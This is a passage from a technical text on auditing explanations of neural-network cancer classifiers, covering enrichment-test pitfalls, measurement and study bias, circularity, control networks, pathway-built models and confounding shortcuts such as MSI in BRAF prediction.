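But rejecting a self-contained null hypothesis can mean very little. In Bontonou and colleagues' data, about 90% of genes differed between breast tumours and healthy tissue, so nearly every pathway would contain some of these genes. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* compared both kinds of test on real data. Two self-contained methods often declared every gene set significant, while several competitive ones, including GSEA, often declared none. A claim that a network has picked out a particular pathway requires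 a competitive test.

GSEA with shuffled labels uses a competitive score, which compares genes in the set with genes outside it, but shuffling removes every gene's association with the label. Wu and Smyth call this a hybrid test and note that its null hypothesis is hard to define. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that shuffling labels also works poorly with fewer than about seven samples per group.

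CAMERA is competitive and allows for correlation, but it has weaknesses. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* criticises its assumption that all genes in a set have the same variance, which is false for most sets. The software also offers a preset correlation of 0.01 for every set, which RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* describes as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that are easy to interpret. In the example with 50 genes, this preset lowers the z-score only from 3.1 to 2.5. Trying several values is safer. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, for example, tested its three main datasets with correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 and with a correlation estimated separately for each set.

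An auditor who applies CAMERA to attributions has to measure the correlation between the attributions themselves, across networks retrained on shuffled labels. CAMERA estimates the correlation $r$ from gene expression, which is reasonable when the scores measure differences in expression. But when two genes are perfectly correlated in expression, one can receive all the attribution and the other none.

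### Genes that are easy to measure

RNA sequencing breaks RNA into fragments and counts how many come from each gene. A gene produces more fragments if it is longer or more active. A count of 25 has a random error of about 20%, while a count of 2,500 has one of about 2%. If a tumour raises the activity of two genes with these counts by 15%, only the change in the gene with the higher count will be clear.

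Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010) showed in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* how gene length distorts enrichment tests. Many of the 7,873 functional categories they examined contained unusually long or short genes, so a list that favours long genes will appear enriched for some categories whatever the experiment tested. Dividing the read counts by gene length does not solve the problem, because the counts for short genes are still noisier.

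Their method, GOseq, replaces the assumption that all genes are equally likely to be selected:

1. Find the genes that differ between the groups.
2. Fit a curve for how the chance of being selected rises with gene length.
3. Draw many random lists of the same size, giving each gene the chance that the curve predicts for its length.
4. Count how many of the random lists contain at least as many genes from the category as the real list does.

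In data from prostate cancer cells treated with a male hormone, correcting for gene length changed about 20% of the top categories. "Membrane" fell from 16th to 702nd, and a category for protein production, whose genes are very short, rose from 92nd to 8th. Correcting for each gene's total read count instead changed more than half of the significant categories, and only one category stayed in the top ten.

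The evidence that the corrected results are more accurate is weaker. On liver and kidney samples, the corrected results agreed better with those from microarrays, an older technology without the length bias, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.067.

Measurement bias can also affect attributions, though not always in the same direction. If the inputs aren't rescaled, gradient times input tends to favour highly expressed genes. If every gene is rescaled to the same variance, genes with low counts contribute mostly noise and the network may learn to ignore them. Young and colleagues found that choosing genes by the size of the change in expression, without a statistical test, could even favour short genes. An auditor should therefore plot the share of genes that reach the top list against their expression, variance and length. A clear slope in any plot is a sign of bias.

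Matched sampling corrects for biases due to gene expression, variance and length. The auditor sorts the background into groups of genes that are similar in all three, then builds each random list by replacing every top gene with a random one from its group. Suppose a background of 10,000 genes contains 400 cancer genes, and 15 of them are in a network's top 200. An unmatched random list would contain eight on average, and the hypergeometric p-value is 0.014. But if 320 of the cancer genes and 180 of the top genes are in the more highly expressed half of the background, a list matched for expression would contain an average of 180 × 320/5,000 + 20 × 80/5,000 ≈ 12 cancer genes, and the p-value is about 0.20.

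Matching on expression can also remove real biology, since a gene may be highly expressed in a tumour because the tumour depends on it. Young and colleagues recommend always correcting for length, which is a technical effect, but correcting for expression only if the question requires it. The safest course is to report the result with and without matching on expression. If only the unmatched result is significant, the auditor can't tell whether the network found cancer genes or just highly expressed ones.

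*Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) avoids sampling by including gene length as an extra variable in a regression. *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* notes that some newer software reduces the length bias earlier, when it counts fragments.

The effect of gene length can also vary between samples, which makes the measured expression of long genes rise and fall together. Correcting for this correlation can help. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA, which makes this correction, to seven datasets in which a simpler test had found both a true enrichment and a false one. CAMERA removed the false result in all seven but missed the true one in two.

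### Genes that researchers have studied most

A curated list can only include genes that someone has investigated. A gene with thousands of papers has had many more chances to be linked to cancer than a gene with five. De Magalhães (2022), in *Every gene can (and presumably will) be associated with cancer*, found that about 88% of the human genes with any publications had at least one that mentioned cancer. Ten genes picked at random from that group would all have such a paper about 28% of the time, so finding one for all ten genes in Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza's network is weak evidence.

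Study bias affects a test when the top list also favours well-studied genes. This can easily happen, for instance if the developers dropped poorly annotated genes from the inputs. An auditor can detect the bias by testing whether the top list is also enriched for genes linked to unrelated conditions, such as asthma or kidney stones. If that enrichment is almost as strong as the enrichment for cancer genes, the overlap probably reflects how much researchers have studied the genes.

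One remedy is to compare the top genes with random genes that have about as many publications. But this comparison would be too strict, because TP53 is widely studied for its role in cancer, and many of the genes with as many papers are cancer genes too. Counting only papers that don't mention cancer reduces the problem. Another remedy is to use a reference set built by testing every gene in the same way, as IntOGen does with mutations.

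### The 22 prognostic genes

The Human Protein Atlas also tests genes systematically, but so many are prognostic that a match may mean little. *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* reports 22 matches among the top 40 genes of a network that distinguishes 66 cancer patients from 11 healthy donors by their blood cells. These 22 genes were prognostic in at least one of the study's four cancers, and another seven were prognostic in other cancers. The researchers present this as evidence that the network captures plausible biology, but the main text does not report how many of 40 random genes would be prognostic.

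The Human Protein Atlas calls a gene prognostic if its expression in the tumour predicts survival. According to the Atlas's *The Cancer resource*, the software divides patients into those with high and low expression, trying every cut-off between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and keeps the one with the lowest p-value. If that p-value is below 0.001, the gene counts as prognostic. Searching for the best cut-off makes this threshold much less strict than it looks. By Miller and Siegmund's 1982 approximation, a gene unrelated to survival has about a 1.7% chance of passing. If none of the 14,005 genes analysed for each cancer were related to survival, about 240 would still pass.

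The actual numbers are often far higher. *Identification of Prognostic Organic Cation and Anion Transporters in Different Cancer Entities* found between 57 prognostic genes, for testicular cancer, and 5,964, for kidney cancer, in an earlier version of the Atlas. For liver cancer, one of the four in the blood study, the Human Protein Atlas' *The liver cancer proteome* gives 2,877, about 14% of all protein-coding genes. The other three cancers would add more. The significance of the 22 matches depends on the combined share:

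| Share of background genes that are prognostic | Expected in a random 40 | Chance of 22 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (liver cancer alone) | 6 | below 1 in 100 million |
| 30% | 12 | 0.0009 |
| 40% | 16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.32 |

The overlap is therefore probably larger than chance would produce, unless genes labelled prognostic in at least one of the four cancers make up more than about 40% of the background. The right background is the set of highly variable genes that the network received. The share could be higher there than in the whole genome, because the Atlas never labels a gene prognostic if its expression in the tumour is very low, and such genes may be less likely to vary noticeably in blood. The researchers could settle the question by looking up all the network's input genes in the Atlas.

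The larger count, 29 of 40 genes prognostic in some cancer, is much less impressive. *Cancer Research*, a brochure from the supplier Atlas Antibodies, puts the number of prognostic genes in an earlier version of the Atlas at more than 10,000. If 10,000 of the 14,005 genes now analysed were prognostic, a random set of 40 would include about 29 of them. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions.

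The prognostic labels are not very reliable. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Pathology Atlas for deciphering the prognostic features of human cancers*, repeated the analysis in a second group of patients for ten cancers. The two lists of prognostic genes overlapped significantly in only four of the cancers. Liver cancer and glioblastoma, both in the blood study, were among the four, but colon and rectal cancer were not. The Atlas also measures expression in tumours, while the network analyses blood cells, and a gene whose expression in a tumour predicts survival need not distinguish a patient's blood from a healthy donor's.

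### Circularity

A test is circular if the reference set, or the knowledge behind it, had already influenced the analysis. In HallmarkGraph, it determined the inputs. In Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza's network, a database of protein interactions determined which genes the network pooled.

The pathway analysis in the blood study has a related weakness. The researchers grouped genes into modules by how strongly their expression was correlated, then tested the 5% of each module with the highest attributions for enrichment. They found strong enrichment for immune pathways, with p-values as low as 0.000001 for an interferon pathway, and concluded that immune activation is a defining difference between patients and healthy donors. But a random 5% of a module could also be enriched, because the network's inputs came from immune cells and a module of correlated genes often corresponds to a pathway.

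Comparing the top genes with the rest of their module would remove this effect. Suppose a module of 400 genes contains 80 interferon genes, and six of its top 20 are interferon genes. The p-value is about 3 in 100 million when the comparison is with a genome of 20,000 genes that includes 200 interferon genes. It is 0.19 when the comparison is with the module, because 20 random genes from the module would include four interferon genes on average.

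Circularity can also arise when the reference set comes from the same patients as the training data. The Atlas's prognostic genes come from TCGA. If a network is trained on TCGA to predict survival and its top genes match the Atlas, both results may reflect the same chance patterns in those patients. The blood study avoids this because it used its own patients. For a network trained on TCGA, the reference set should come from other patients, such as Yuan and colleagues' second cohorts.

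To detect circularity, an auditor can replace the attributions with random numbers and repeat every later step many times. If the result is still significant in much more than 5% of the runs, the enrichment comes from the procedure rather than the network. This test won't detect knowledge built into the network's structure, so an auditor also needs to compare the network with control networks.

The reference set can also influence which result gets published. Suppose a team trains 20 equally accurate networks and reports the one whose top genes make the most biological sense. Even if none of the networks has learned the biology, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the overlap test at the 5% threshold, assuming their gene lists are independent. Choosing the reference set after seeing the results also makes a false positive more likely, as does trying several cut-offs. With three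 attribution methods, four cut-offs and five reference sets, the team can run 60 analyses and report the best one.

If the team did not fix these choices in advance, the auditor can correct for the search by repeating it on random rankings. Each time, the auditor shuffles the gene names, using the same shuffle for all three attribution methods to preserve the agreement between them. The auditor then runs all 60 analyses and records the smallest p-value. Suppose the team's smallest p-value was 0.004, and 120 of 999 shuffles give a smallest p-value of 0.004 or less. The corrected p-value is (120 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.121. This correction only works if the team kept a record of every analysis it tried, including those left out of the paper.

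## Comparing with untrained, shuffled and scrambled networks

A control network cannot have learned the biology in question, so if its top-ranked features match the reference set as well as the real network's do, the match is not evidence of learning, however small the overlap test's p-value. Replacing the attributions with random numbers is a weaker check because it also discards the network's structure and the data behind the attributions, both of which a control network keeps.

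### Why an untrained network can pick out cancer genes

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it seems odd that its attributions could match any biology. The reason is that many attribution methods multiply a slope by the patient's own expression data. Suppose a network simply adds up weighted expression values, $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and each weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The saliency of gene $i$ is $|w_i|$, which has the same distribution for every gene, so saliency ranks the genes at random. The absolute value of gradient times input is $|w_i|\,x_i$, and its average over many untrained networks is

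$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;x_i.$$

On average, an untrained network ranks genes by their expression. Even in a single untrained network, a gene with an expression of 15 outranks one with an expression of 3 about 87% of the time. Albumin is among the most active genes in many liver tumours, so it will probably rank near the top before training.

Integrated gradients multiplies each gene's slope by its distance from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$. If the baseline is average healthy tissue, an untrained network tends to rank genes by how much their expression differs between the tumour and healthy tissue. This ranking could match a cancer reference set very well because of the choice of baseline alone. The slopes in a deeper network are more complicated, but much the same happens if its structure treats all genes alike.

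### Four controls

Each control removes something different, so each tests a different null hypothesis.

| Control | What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What an equally good match implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The weights | Structure, patients, attribution method | Training did not produce the match |
| Shuffled labels | Which patient has which label | Structure, training procedure, correlations between genes | The match does not depend on the disease labels |
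| Scrambled pathways | Which genes belong to which pathway | Labels, number and size of the pathways | The real pathways did not produce the match |
| Expression-matched random genes | The genes on the top list | Expression levels on the list | Highly expressed genes match the reference set anyway |

The procedure is the same for all four types of control. The auditor chooses a statistic, such as the number of reference genes in the top 200, and calculates it for the real network. The auditor then makes $B$ controls and repeats the whole analysis on each, with the same patients, baseline, cut-off and reference set. If $b$ of the controls do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, as in the label permutation test.

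Suppose a network's top 200 genes include 30 that are liver-specific. If 200 of the 10,000 background genes are liver-specific, a random list of 200 would contain four on average, and the hypergeometric p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵. The auditor then runs 99 untrained networks and finds that 11 of them have 30 or more liver-specific genes in their top 200. The p-value against this control is 12/100, or 0.12. The list is enriched for liver genes, but there is little evidence that training caused the enrichment.

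Untrained networks require the least work of any control network, because the auditor only has to draw new starting weights and compute the attributions. Bontonou and colleagues averaged attributions over the patients whom the network classified correctly, but an untrained network choosing among 33 tumour types classifies only about 3% of patients correctly. The auditor should therefore use the same patients for every network and explain the network's score for each patient's true tumour type.

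Shuffling the labels requires retraining the network. Many developers stop training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, but with shuffled labels it barely improves at all, so the same rule would leave the network almost untrained. The p-value would still be valid, but the control would add little to the comparison with untrained networks. A second batch of networks, trained on shuffled labels for as many rounds as the real network, shows which genes a network relies on when it memorises patients. These will often be genes that vary a lot between patients, and a reference set may contain many of them.

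The auditor can scramble pathways by repeatedly picking two links at random, say gene A to pathway P and gene B to pathway Q, and swapping them so that A belongs to Q and B to P. If either new link already exists, the auditor skips the swap. After many thousands of swaps the memberships are random, but each gene still belongs to the same number of pathways and each pathway still has the same number of genes. The auditor then trains the scrambled network on the real labels.

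The expression-matched control, the matched sampling used to correct for measurement bias, needs no network. It is quick but may be too easy to beat. In liver tumours, for example, few genes are expressed nearly as highly as albumin, so albumin's match may be a much less active gene.

If an auditor averages the attributions of several trained networks, say 20, each control should also be an average over the same number of networks. Averaging reduces noise, so an averaged list would have an unfair advantage over lists from single untrained networks.

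### A test on 33 tumour types

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, preprint, 3 December 2026) applied several of these controls to a single classifier. The network combines convolution, which looks for patterns in neighbouring inputs, with attention, which weights inputs by their relevance to each other. It received all 60,660 annotated gene features in the TCGA expression data, with no preselection for cancer genes. According to the abstract, it correctly classified 93.1% of test samples among 33 tumour types.

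Ranking genes by gradient times input produced a list that most biologists would find convincing, including KLK3, which encodes the prostate protein PSA, along with albumin for the liver, thyroglobulin for the thyroid and a surfactant protein for the lung. Grundy compared the lists with perturbation signatures from MSigDB, which are sets of genes whose activity changed when researchers treated cells with a drug or altered a gene. The comparison found 54 significant associations at a false discovery rate of 5%, compared with an average of 14.9 for expression-matched random sets and none for plain saliency.

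The figure of 14.9 shows that the usual enrichment test can mislead. If the test's null hypothesis described these random sets, most of them would have no significant associations at a 5% false discovery rate. They had about 15 because highly expressed genes are over-represented in the signatures. An analyst who ran only the standard test could have reported these associations as significant, even though the genes were picked at random.

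The real network produced 3.6 times as many associations as random gene sets matched for expression. But two other rankings also beat this control, one from untrained networks and one that ordered genes by mean expression. Their associations were specific to tumour types and fitted the right tissues. The abstract gives no counts for these two rankings, so it is unclear how many of the 54 associations depended on training. The results do show that neither finding associations with the right tissue nor beating expression-matched genes proves that a network has learned biology.

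Grundy then tested faithfulness by replacing the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measuring how much the classification margin fell. The margin is normally the score for the correct type minus the highest score for any other type. It is measured in logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Each extra logit of margin makes the correct type about 2.7 times as probable relative to the highest-scoring other type.

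| Ranking that supplied the ten genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | 17.1 |
| Saliency | below 1 |
| Expression-matched random genes | below 1 |

This test separates the trained rankings from the controls, but the untrained ranking still had more than two thirds of the effect of the trained ones. The fair measure of what training added is the difference of about nine logits between the trained and untrained rankings. Comparing the trained ranking only with random genes would have given a difference of more than 27 logits.

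High expression alone can't explain the effect of the untrained ranking, because random genes matched for expression had almost no effect. A more likely explanation is that some genes, such as albumin, are both extremely active and specific to one tissue. They rank high without training because they are so active, and the trained network relies on them because they are specific to a tissue.

The abstract reports each fall as a single number. To calculate a p-value, an auditor would need the falls for many untrained networks. If 99 untrained networks had falls of 12 to 25 logits, a fall of 28.6 would have a p-value of 0.01, but if ten of the 99 had falls above 28.6, the p-value would be 0.11. A large fall also doesn't always change the diagnosis, since a patient whose margin started at 40 logits would keep the right label after losing 28.6.

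The lists were also unstable. The mean Jaccard index was 0.20 between different configurations of the model and 0.23 between random initialisations, which means that two lists of equal length share about 33% and 37% of their genes, respectively. So although training clearly affects the ranking, a gene's place on one network's list is weak evidence that it would appear on another's.

Grundy concludes that enrichment alone cannot show that an explanation reflects the classifier, and that the signatures mostly reflect tissue identity rather than processes specific to cancer. Signatures of tissue identity are acceptable in a network that only has to name the tumour type, but they undermine any claim that the network has discovered how these cancers work.

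An auditor could test such a claim with another control network, trained to recognise organs from healthy samples only, so that it cannot have learned anything about cancer. If its top genes matched the same signatures, the original network's matches would be evidence that it had learned about organs. For a network that distinguishes tumours from healthy tissue, shuffling the tumour and healthy labels within each organ serves the same purpose, because it removes the link between genes and cancer but keeps the link between genes and organs.

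### When attributions beat expression

Expression does not always explain so much of the result. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, studied networks pretrained on large collections of single cells and then adapted to particular tasks. One task was to identify types of blood and brain cells, using about 61,000 samples for each tissue. The team froze the networks, trained a linear classifier on their output, and then checked whether the genes with the highest attributions were established markers of each cell type.

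The attributions ranked markers near the top much more reliably than expression values did. On the task of distinguishing 22 subtypes of blood cell, they also matched the markers better when the network's prediction was correct than when it was wrong. A ranking by expression has no obvious reason to get worse when the network makes a mistake, so this is decent evidence that the attributions reflect something the network does. An untrained network would still be a stricter control than expression values.

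Expression is particularly hard to rule out as an explanation for some of these networks. The Cell2Sentence models receive each cell as a list of gene names in order of expression, so a gene's position in the list indicates its expression level. The attributions were concentrated at the start of the list and declined steadily along it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't prove that the models rely on position, because the most highly expressed genes may also be the most informative.

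For a second task, predicting how cells respond when an experimenter alters a gene, the team used simulated data with known links between 128 genes. As controls, it prepared five networks with entirely random weights and five that kept the main network's training but had random weights in the part added for the task. Comparing the two kinds of control can show whether a match comes from the general training or from the adaptation to the task. Five networks of each kind are enough to reveal a large gap, but the smallest p-value they allow is 1/6.

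### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has the same problem in a harder form. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and it gives examples for most of the common methods. Saliency maps of images can still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights. Methods that search for interpretable features inside language models also find them in random networks, as do some methods that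 intervene on a network's internal parts to find causes.

The design carries over directly to cancer classifiers, although the paper's experiments use language models. In one experiment, small classifiers called probes used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. The researchers then put random weights into BERT 100 times and trained probes on each version. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer.

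A probe can succeed on a random network because the input already contains much of the answer. Words such as "awful" remain detectable after passing through random layers. Similarly, a tumour's expression profile contains information about its tissue of origin, and a random network passes that information on.

In a second experiment, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, a network passed the test. The first-layer representation of the words explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher, and the difference was highly significant by the final layers. The comparison with random layers attributes only this difference to the trained layers, whereas a comparison with guessing would have attributed all of the geographical knowledge to them.

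A network that fails this test may still have learned something. Its difference from the comparison networks may be too small for the test to detect, or the statistic may measure the wrong thing. In the film review experiment, the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random versions, although none reached significance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also claims, slightly too strongly, that no dead salmon can remain if the controls have completely random weights. With a threshold of 5%, about one untrained network in 20 would still pass when tested against other untrained networks.

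### Explanations as estimates

The paper considers comparison with random networks an easy test to pass. Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimated parameter, like the average effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would report how uncertain the estimate is and which alternatives they tested it against. For a cancer classifier, this means stating in advance what the explanation should account for (for instance, which genes change the score when replaced), what form it may take (a list of 100 genes) and how to measure its errors.

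The paper suggests alternatives to complete randomisation. An auditor can randomise only one block of layers to see whether that block matters, or use a version of the network saved partway through training. If the enrichment is already at its final level when the network's accuracy is still poor, the enrichment probably has little to do with what makes the final network accurate.

One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and better methods will remove them. The paper's reply is that many of the proposed improvements are themselves statistical controls, introduced one case at a time. Grundy's results partly support this reply. The method does matter, since saliency failed and gradient times input did much better. But gradient times input still needs an untrained control because it multiplies the gradient by expression.

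A harder problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off one node doesn't change the output, because the other node reproduces it. "The network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" therefore all pass this test, and preferring the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between the first two. Deciding between them takes a different experiment. When the input is 0, forcing either node to 1 changes the output, so the network uses both.

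Correlated genes also allow several explanations to fit a cancer classifier equally well, and comparing it with a control network can't determine which is right. Comparison with an untrained network may show that a gene list depends on training, even though a different list would have passed equally well. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. For a gene list, that could mean reporting which genes are interchangeable instead of naming one from each group.

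The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. A laboratory can reasonably use an untested gene list to decide what to study next, as long as it doesn't present the list as a finding.

### Networks with pathways built in

Some developers build biological knowledge into the network. Each hidden node stands for a gene or a pathway, and nodes are connected only where a database records a relationship between them. After training, the developers calculate an importance score for each node and use the scores to identify the pathways that matter. P-NET, one of the best-known examples, represents 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. Its developers trained it on genomic data from 1,013 patients to distinguish primary from metastatic prostate cancer.

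Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights. All versions predicted about equally well, and many nodes kept similar scores, but others did not. In two layers, the top node of the published network ranked second in the retrained networks. A similar network called DTox was far less stable, with correlations between the scores of two training runs ranging from 0.98 to −0.98.

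A node's score can be stable across training runs because of the network's structure rather than the data. A pathway node that receives information from many genes may get a high score whatever the data contain, because it receives more information than a node connected to only five. Esser-Skala and Fortelny isolated this effect with artificial patients in whom every input perfectly predicted the label. All inputs were equally informative, so any difference between the nodes' scores had to come from the network's structure. Some nodes consistently scored high across about 50 training runs.

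P-NET networks trained on shuffled labels predicted no better than chance on new patients, yet their node scores were reproducible and about as large as those from networks trained on the real labels. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the artificial patients. P-NET already adjusts each node's score for its number of direct connections, but the bias remained because it depends on all the paths through a node, including indirect ones.

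To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each node's score under shuffled labels from its real score. A positive difference means that the node matters more than expected from the structure alone. The difference was strongly positive for the androgen receptor gene AR, as expected, since male hormones drive most prostate cancers. It was also positive for MDM4, which P-NET's developers had followed up with experiments, but negative for TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes.

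A high score for TP53 is not evidence that the network learned something about metastasis, because networks trained on shuffled labels also give it a high score. This does not show that TP53 is unimportant in prostate cancer. The shuffled networks may give TP53 a high score partly because it is mutated in many patients, which makes it useful for memorising them. If so, the correction removes an effect of the data as well as an effect of the network's structure.

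The researchers also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. The raw node scores for any two cancers had correlations between 0.55 and 0.83, so the network appeared to find much the same biology in all four. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47, as expected if the network's structure had been producing the similarity. Subtracting a noisy number would also lower the correlations, but noise is a less likely explanation because the scores were reproducible between training runs.

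These differences are not p-values, and calculating a p-value for each node would take many more networks. With 51 shuffled networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/52, or 0.019. For any of the 9,229 gene nodes to pass a 5% false discovery rate, at least 3,550 would have to reach that minimum. An auditor with limited computing time would do better to name a few nodes in advance and test only those.

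Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 networks of this kind and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and only one, DTox, whose developers had compared its explanations with those from networks trained on shuffled labels.

### Scrambling the pathways

Shuffling the labels tests whether a node's score depends on the disease. To test whether the biological knowledge in the network contributes anything, an auditor has to scramble that knowledge and keep the real labels.

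The idea is older than the current networks. In *A critical evaluation of network and pathway based classifiers for outcome prediction*, Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2011) examined three methods that combine genes into larger features using pathway databases or maps of protein interactions. Two average the expression of related genes, which should reduce noise. The methods' developers had reported that these features predicted breast cancer outcome better than single genes did, but each team had used its own datasets and test procedure.

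Staiger and colleagues tested all three on the same six breast cancer datasets, training on one and testing on another for each of the 30 possible pairs. They used simple classifiers, mainly one that assigns a patient to the group with the closest average profile. None of the combined features beat single genes. The number of features, the choice of starting genes, the number of patients and the mix of patients did not explain this result.

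Staiger and colleagues then made 25 randomised versions of the knowledge sources, which destroyed the biological information in them. "To our astonishment", they report, classifiers built on these versions performed about as well as those built on the real ones. The result is less surprising given work published the same year, which found that most random gene sets predict breast cancer outcome, so a scrambled pathway would be expected to do so too.

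*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion for neural networks in a much broader study. It compared 15 published pathway-based models with versions that had the same sparsity, meaning the same share of missing connections, but random links between genes and pathways. A sparse network has fewer weights to fit, which can help when there are many genes and few patients. The team suspected that this was the real benefit of using pathways.

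The researchers trained each model and its random version 20 times. The random version did significantly better for three models (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN), and the other 12 showed no significant difference. To rule out a lucky scramble, the researchers made 30 more for each of five models that were fast enough to retrain, and the results were similar. They also varied the sparsity of these five models from 60% to 99%. The sparsity set by the pathways was never clearly the best, and in two models it was significantly worse than the best level.

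Real pathways could still provide a small benefit despite the lack of significant differences, and repeated runs on the same data are weak evidence of how the models would compare on other patients. But a substantial benefit should have appeared in at least a few of the 15 models. Developers who claim that their network predicts better because of its pathways now need to compare it with a version whose pathways are scrambled.

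The results on interpretation are harder to assess. A public database links 21 of DeepKEGG's top 100 features to tumours, compared with 20 for the version with random pathways. Caranzano and colleagues take this as a sign that both versions find relevant biomarkers. Using the real pathways made almost no difference to the count, but whether either count beats chance depends on what share of all the candidate features the database links to tumours.

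A scrambled network can still rank individual genes sensibly because scrambling leaves the expression data and the labels intact, so a gene that predicts the disease still does. In two other models, the feature rankings from the real and random versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56. These correlations are only moderate, so the pathways may influence which features a network uses, even if they don't improve its predictions.

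Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons why real pathways don't help. Databases cover only some of the genes, so a network built on them may exclude important ones. The databases also describe pathways as fixed, although cells change them in disease. A node labelled with one pathway may carry a mixture of unrelated signals, which would make its label misleading. Caranzano and colleagues propose testing maps of protein interactions, which cover more genes, but Staiger and colleagues' tests with randomised maps are a reason for caution.

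The strongest argument for using real pathways is that they make a network easier to interpret at equal accuracy. P-NET offers some support for this, since AR stood out in the comparison with shuffled labels. But neither overall accuracy nor a list of genes tests a developer's claim that a particular pathway drives a prediction, because that claim is about a specific node.

Scrambled networks can directly test whether a node's rank reflects its biology or its position in the network. Suppose a node for DNA repair receives 60 genes and ranks third among 300 pathway nodes. In each scrambled network, the node in the same position receives 60 random genes. If that node ranks third or higher in 13 of 99 scrambled networks, the p-value is (13 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.14, and the real node's rank may be due more to its position than to DNA repair. Some of the models that Caranzano and colleagues tested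 took days to train once, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 scrambled networks. With only 19, the real node must outrank its counterpart in all of them.

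## Testing for shortcuts that are not due to chance

A network that relies on a shortcut can outperform every control described so far, because the shortcut predicts the label and the network learned it during training. The network's gene list can also match a cancer reference set if the shortcut is itself part of cancer biology.

An auditor therefore has to name a suspected shortcut and hold it fixed. Let $Y$ be the label, $S$ the network's score and $C$ the suspected confounder, a variable related to both. The null hypothesis is

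$$P(Y=1\mid S,C)=P(Y=1\mid C).$$

The network's score is conditionally independent of the label given a confounder $C$ if the score adds no information about the label once $C$ is known. In that case, the network can be accurate across all patients and still do no better than chance among patients with the same value of $C$.

### A network that detects the wrong abnormality

Some colorectal tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a DNA-repair defect that changes the length of short repeated stretches of DNA. Mutations in the gene BRAF are much more common in these tumours. Suppose a network is supposed to detect BRAF mutations but really detects MSI, and does so perfectly. It predicts a mutation in every tumour with MSI and in no others. In 1,000 invented patients, the results might be:

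| | Tumours with MSI | Other tumours | All tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutated | 80 | 42 | 122 |
| BRAF not mutated | 80 | 798 | 878 |
| Network predicts a mutation | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| AUC for BRAF | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen mutated tumour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmutated one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The network's AUC across all patients is 0.78, and a label permutation test would give this result the lowest possible p-value. Within each subgroup, however, the network gives every tumour the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

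Accuracy alone would not reveal this. The network is right for 95% of the tumours without MSI just by predicting "not mutated" for every one. It is right for 87.8% of all patients, the same as a network that never predicted a mutation.

The same arithmetic works for an imperfect detector. If the score depends only on MSI, the AUC for BRAF is

$$\tfrac12+(p_1-p_0)\left(A-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $A$ is the network's AUC for MSI, $p_1$ is the share of mutated tumours that have MSI (here 66%) and $p_0$ is the share of unmutated tumours that have it (9%). *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, lists AUCs of 0.86 for MSI and 0.79 for BRAF from work published in 2021 on colorectal tumours in TCGA. With the invented proportions, a network that detected only MSI, with an AUC of 0.86, would reach about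 0.70 for BRAF. To reach 0.79, it would need other information, which could be the effects of the mutation or a further shortcut.

Few networks rely on one signal alone, so the auditor also needs to know how a network without the shortcut would behave. Suppose the score depends only on what the BRAF mutation does to the tissue. Mutated tumours would then have the same distribution of scores with or without MSI, as would unmutated tumours, and the AUC in each subgroup would equal the overall AUC. If the AUC falls from 0.80 overall to 0.65 in both subgroups, the network uses MSI or something linked to it, along with other information about the mutation. However, if the mutation looks different in tumours with MSI, even an ideal network might do better in one subgroup.

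### Linked biomarkers in four cancers

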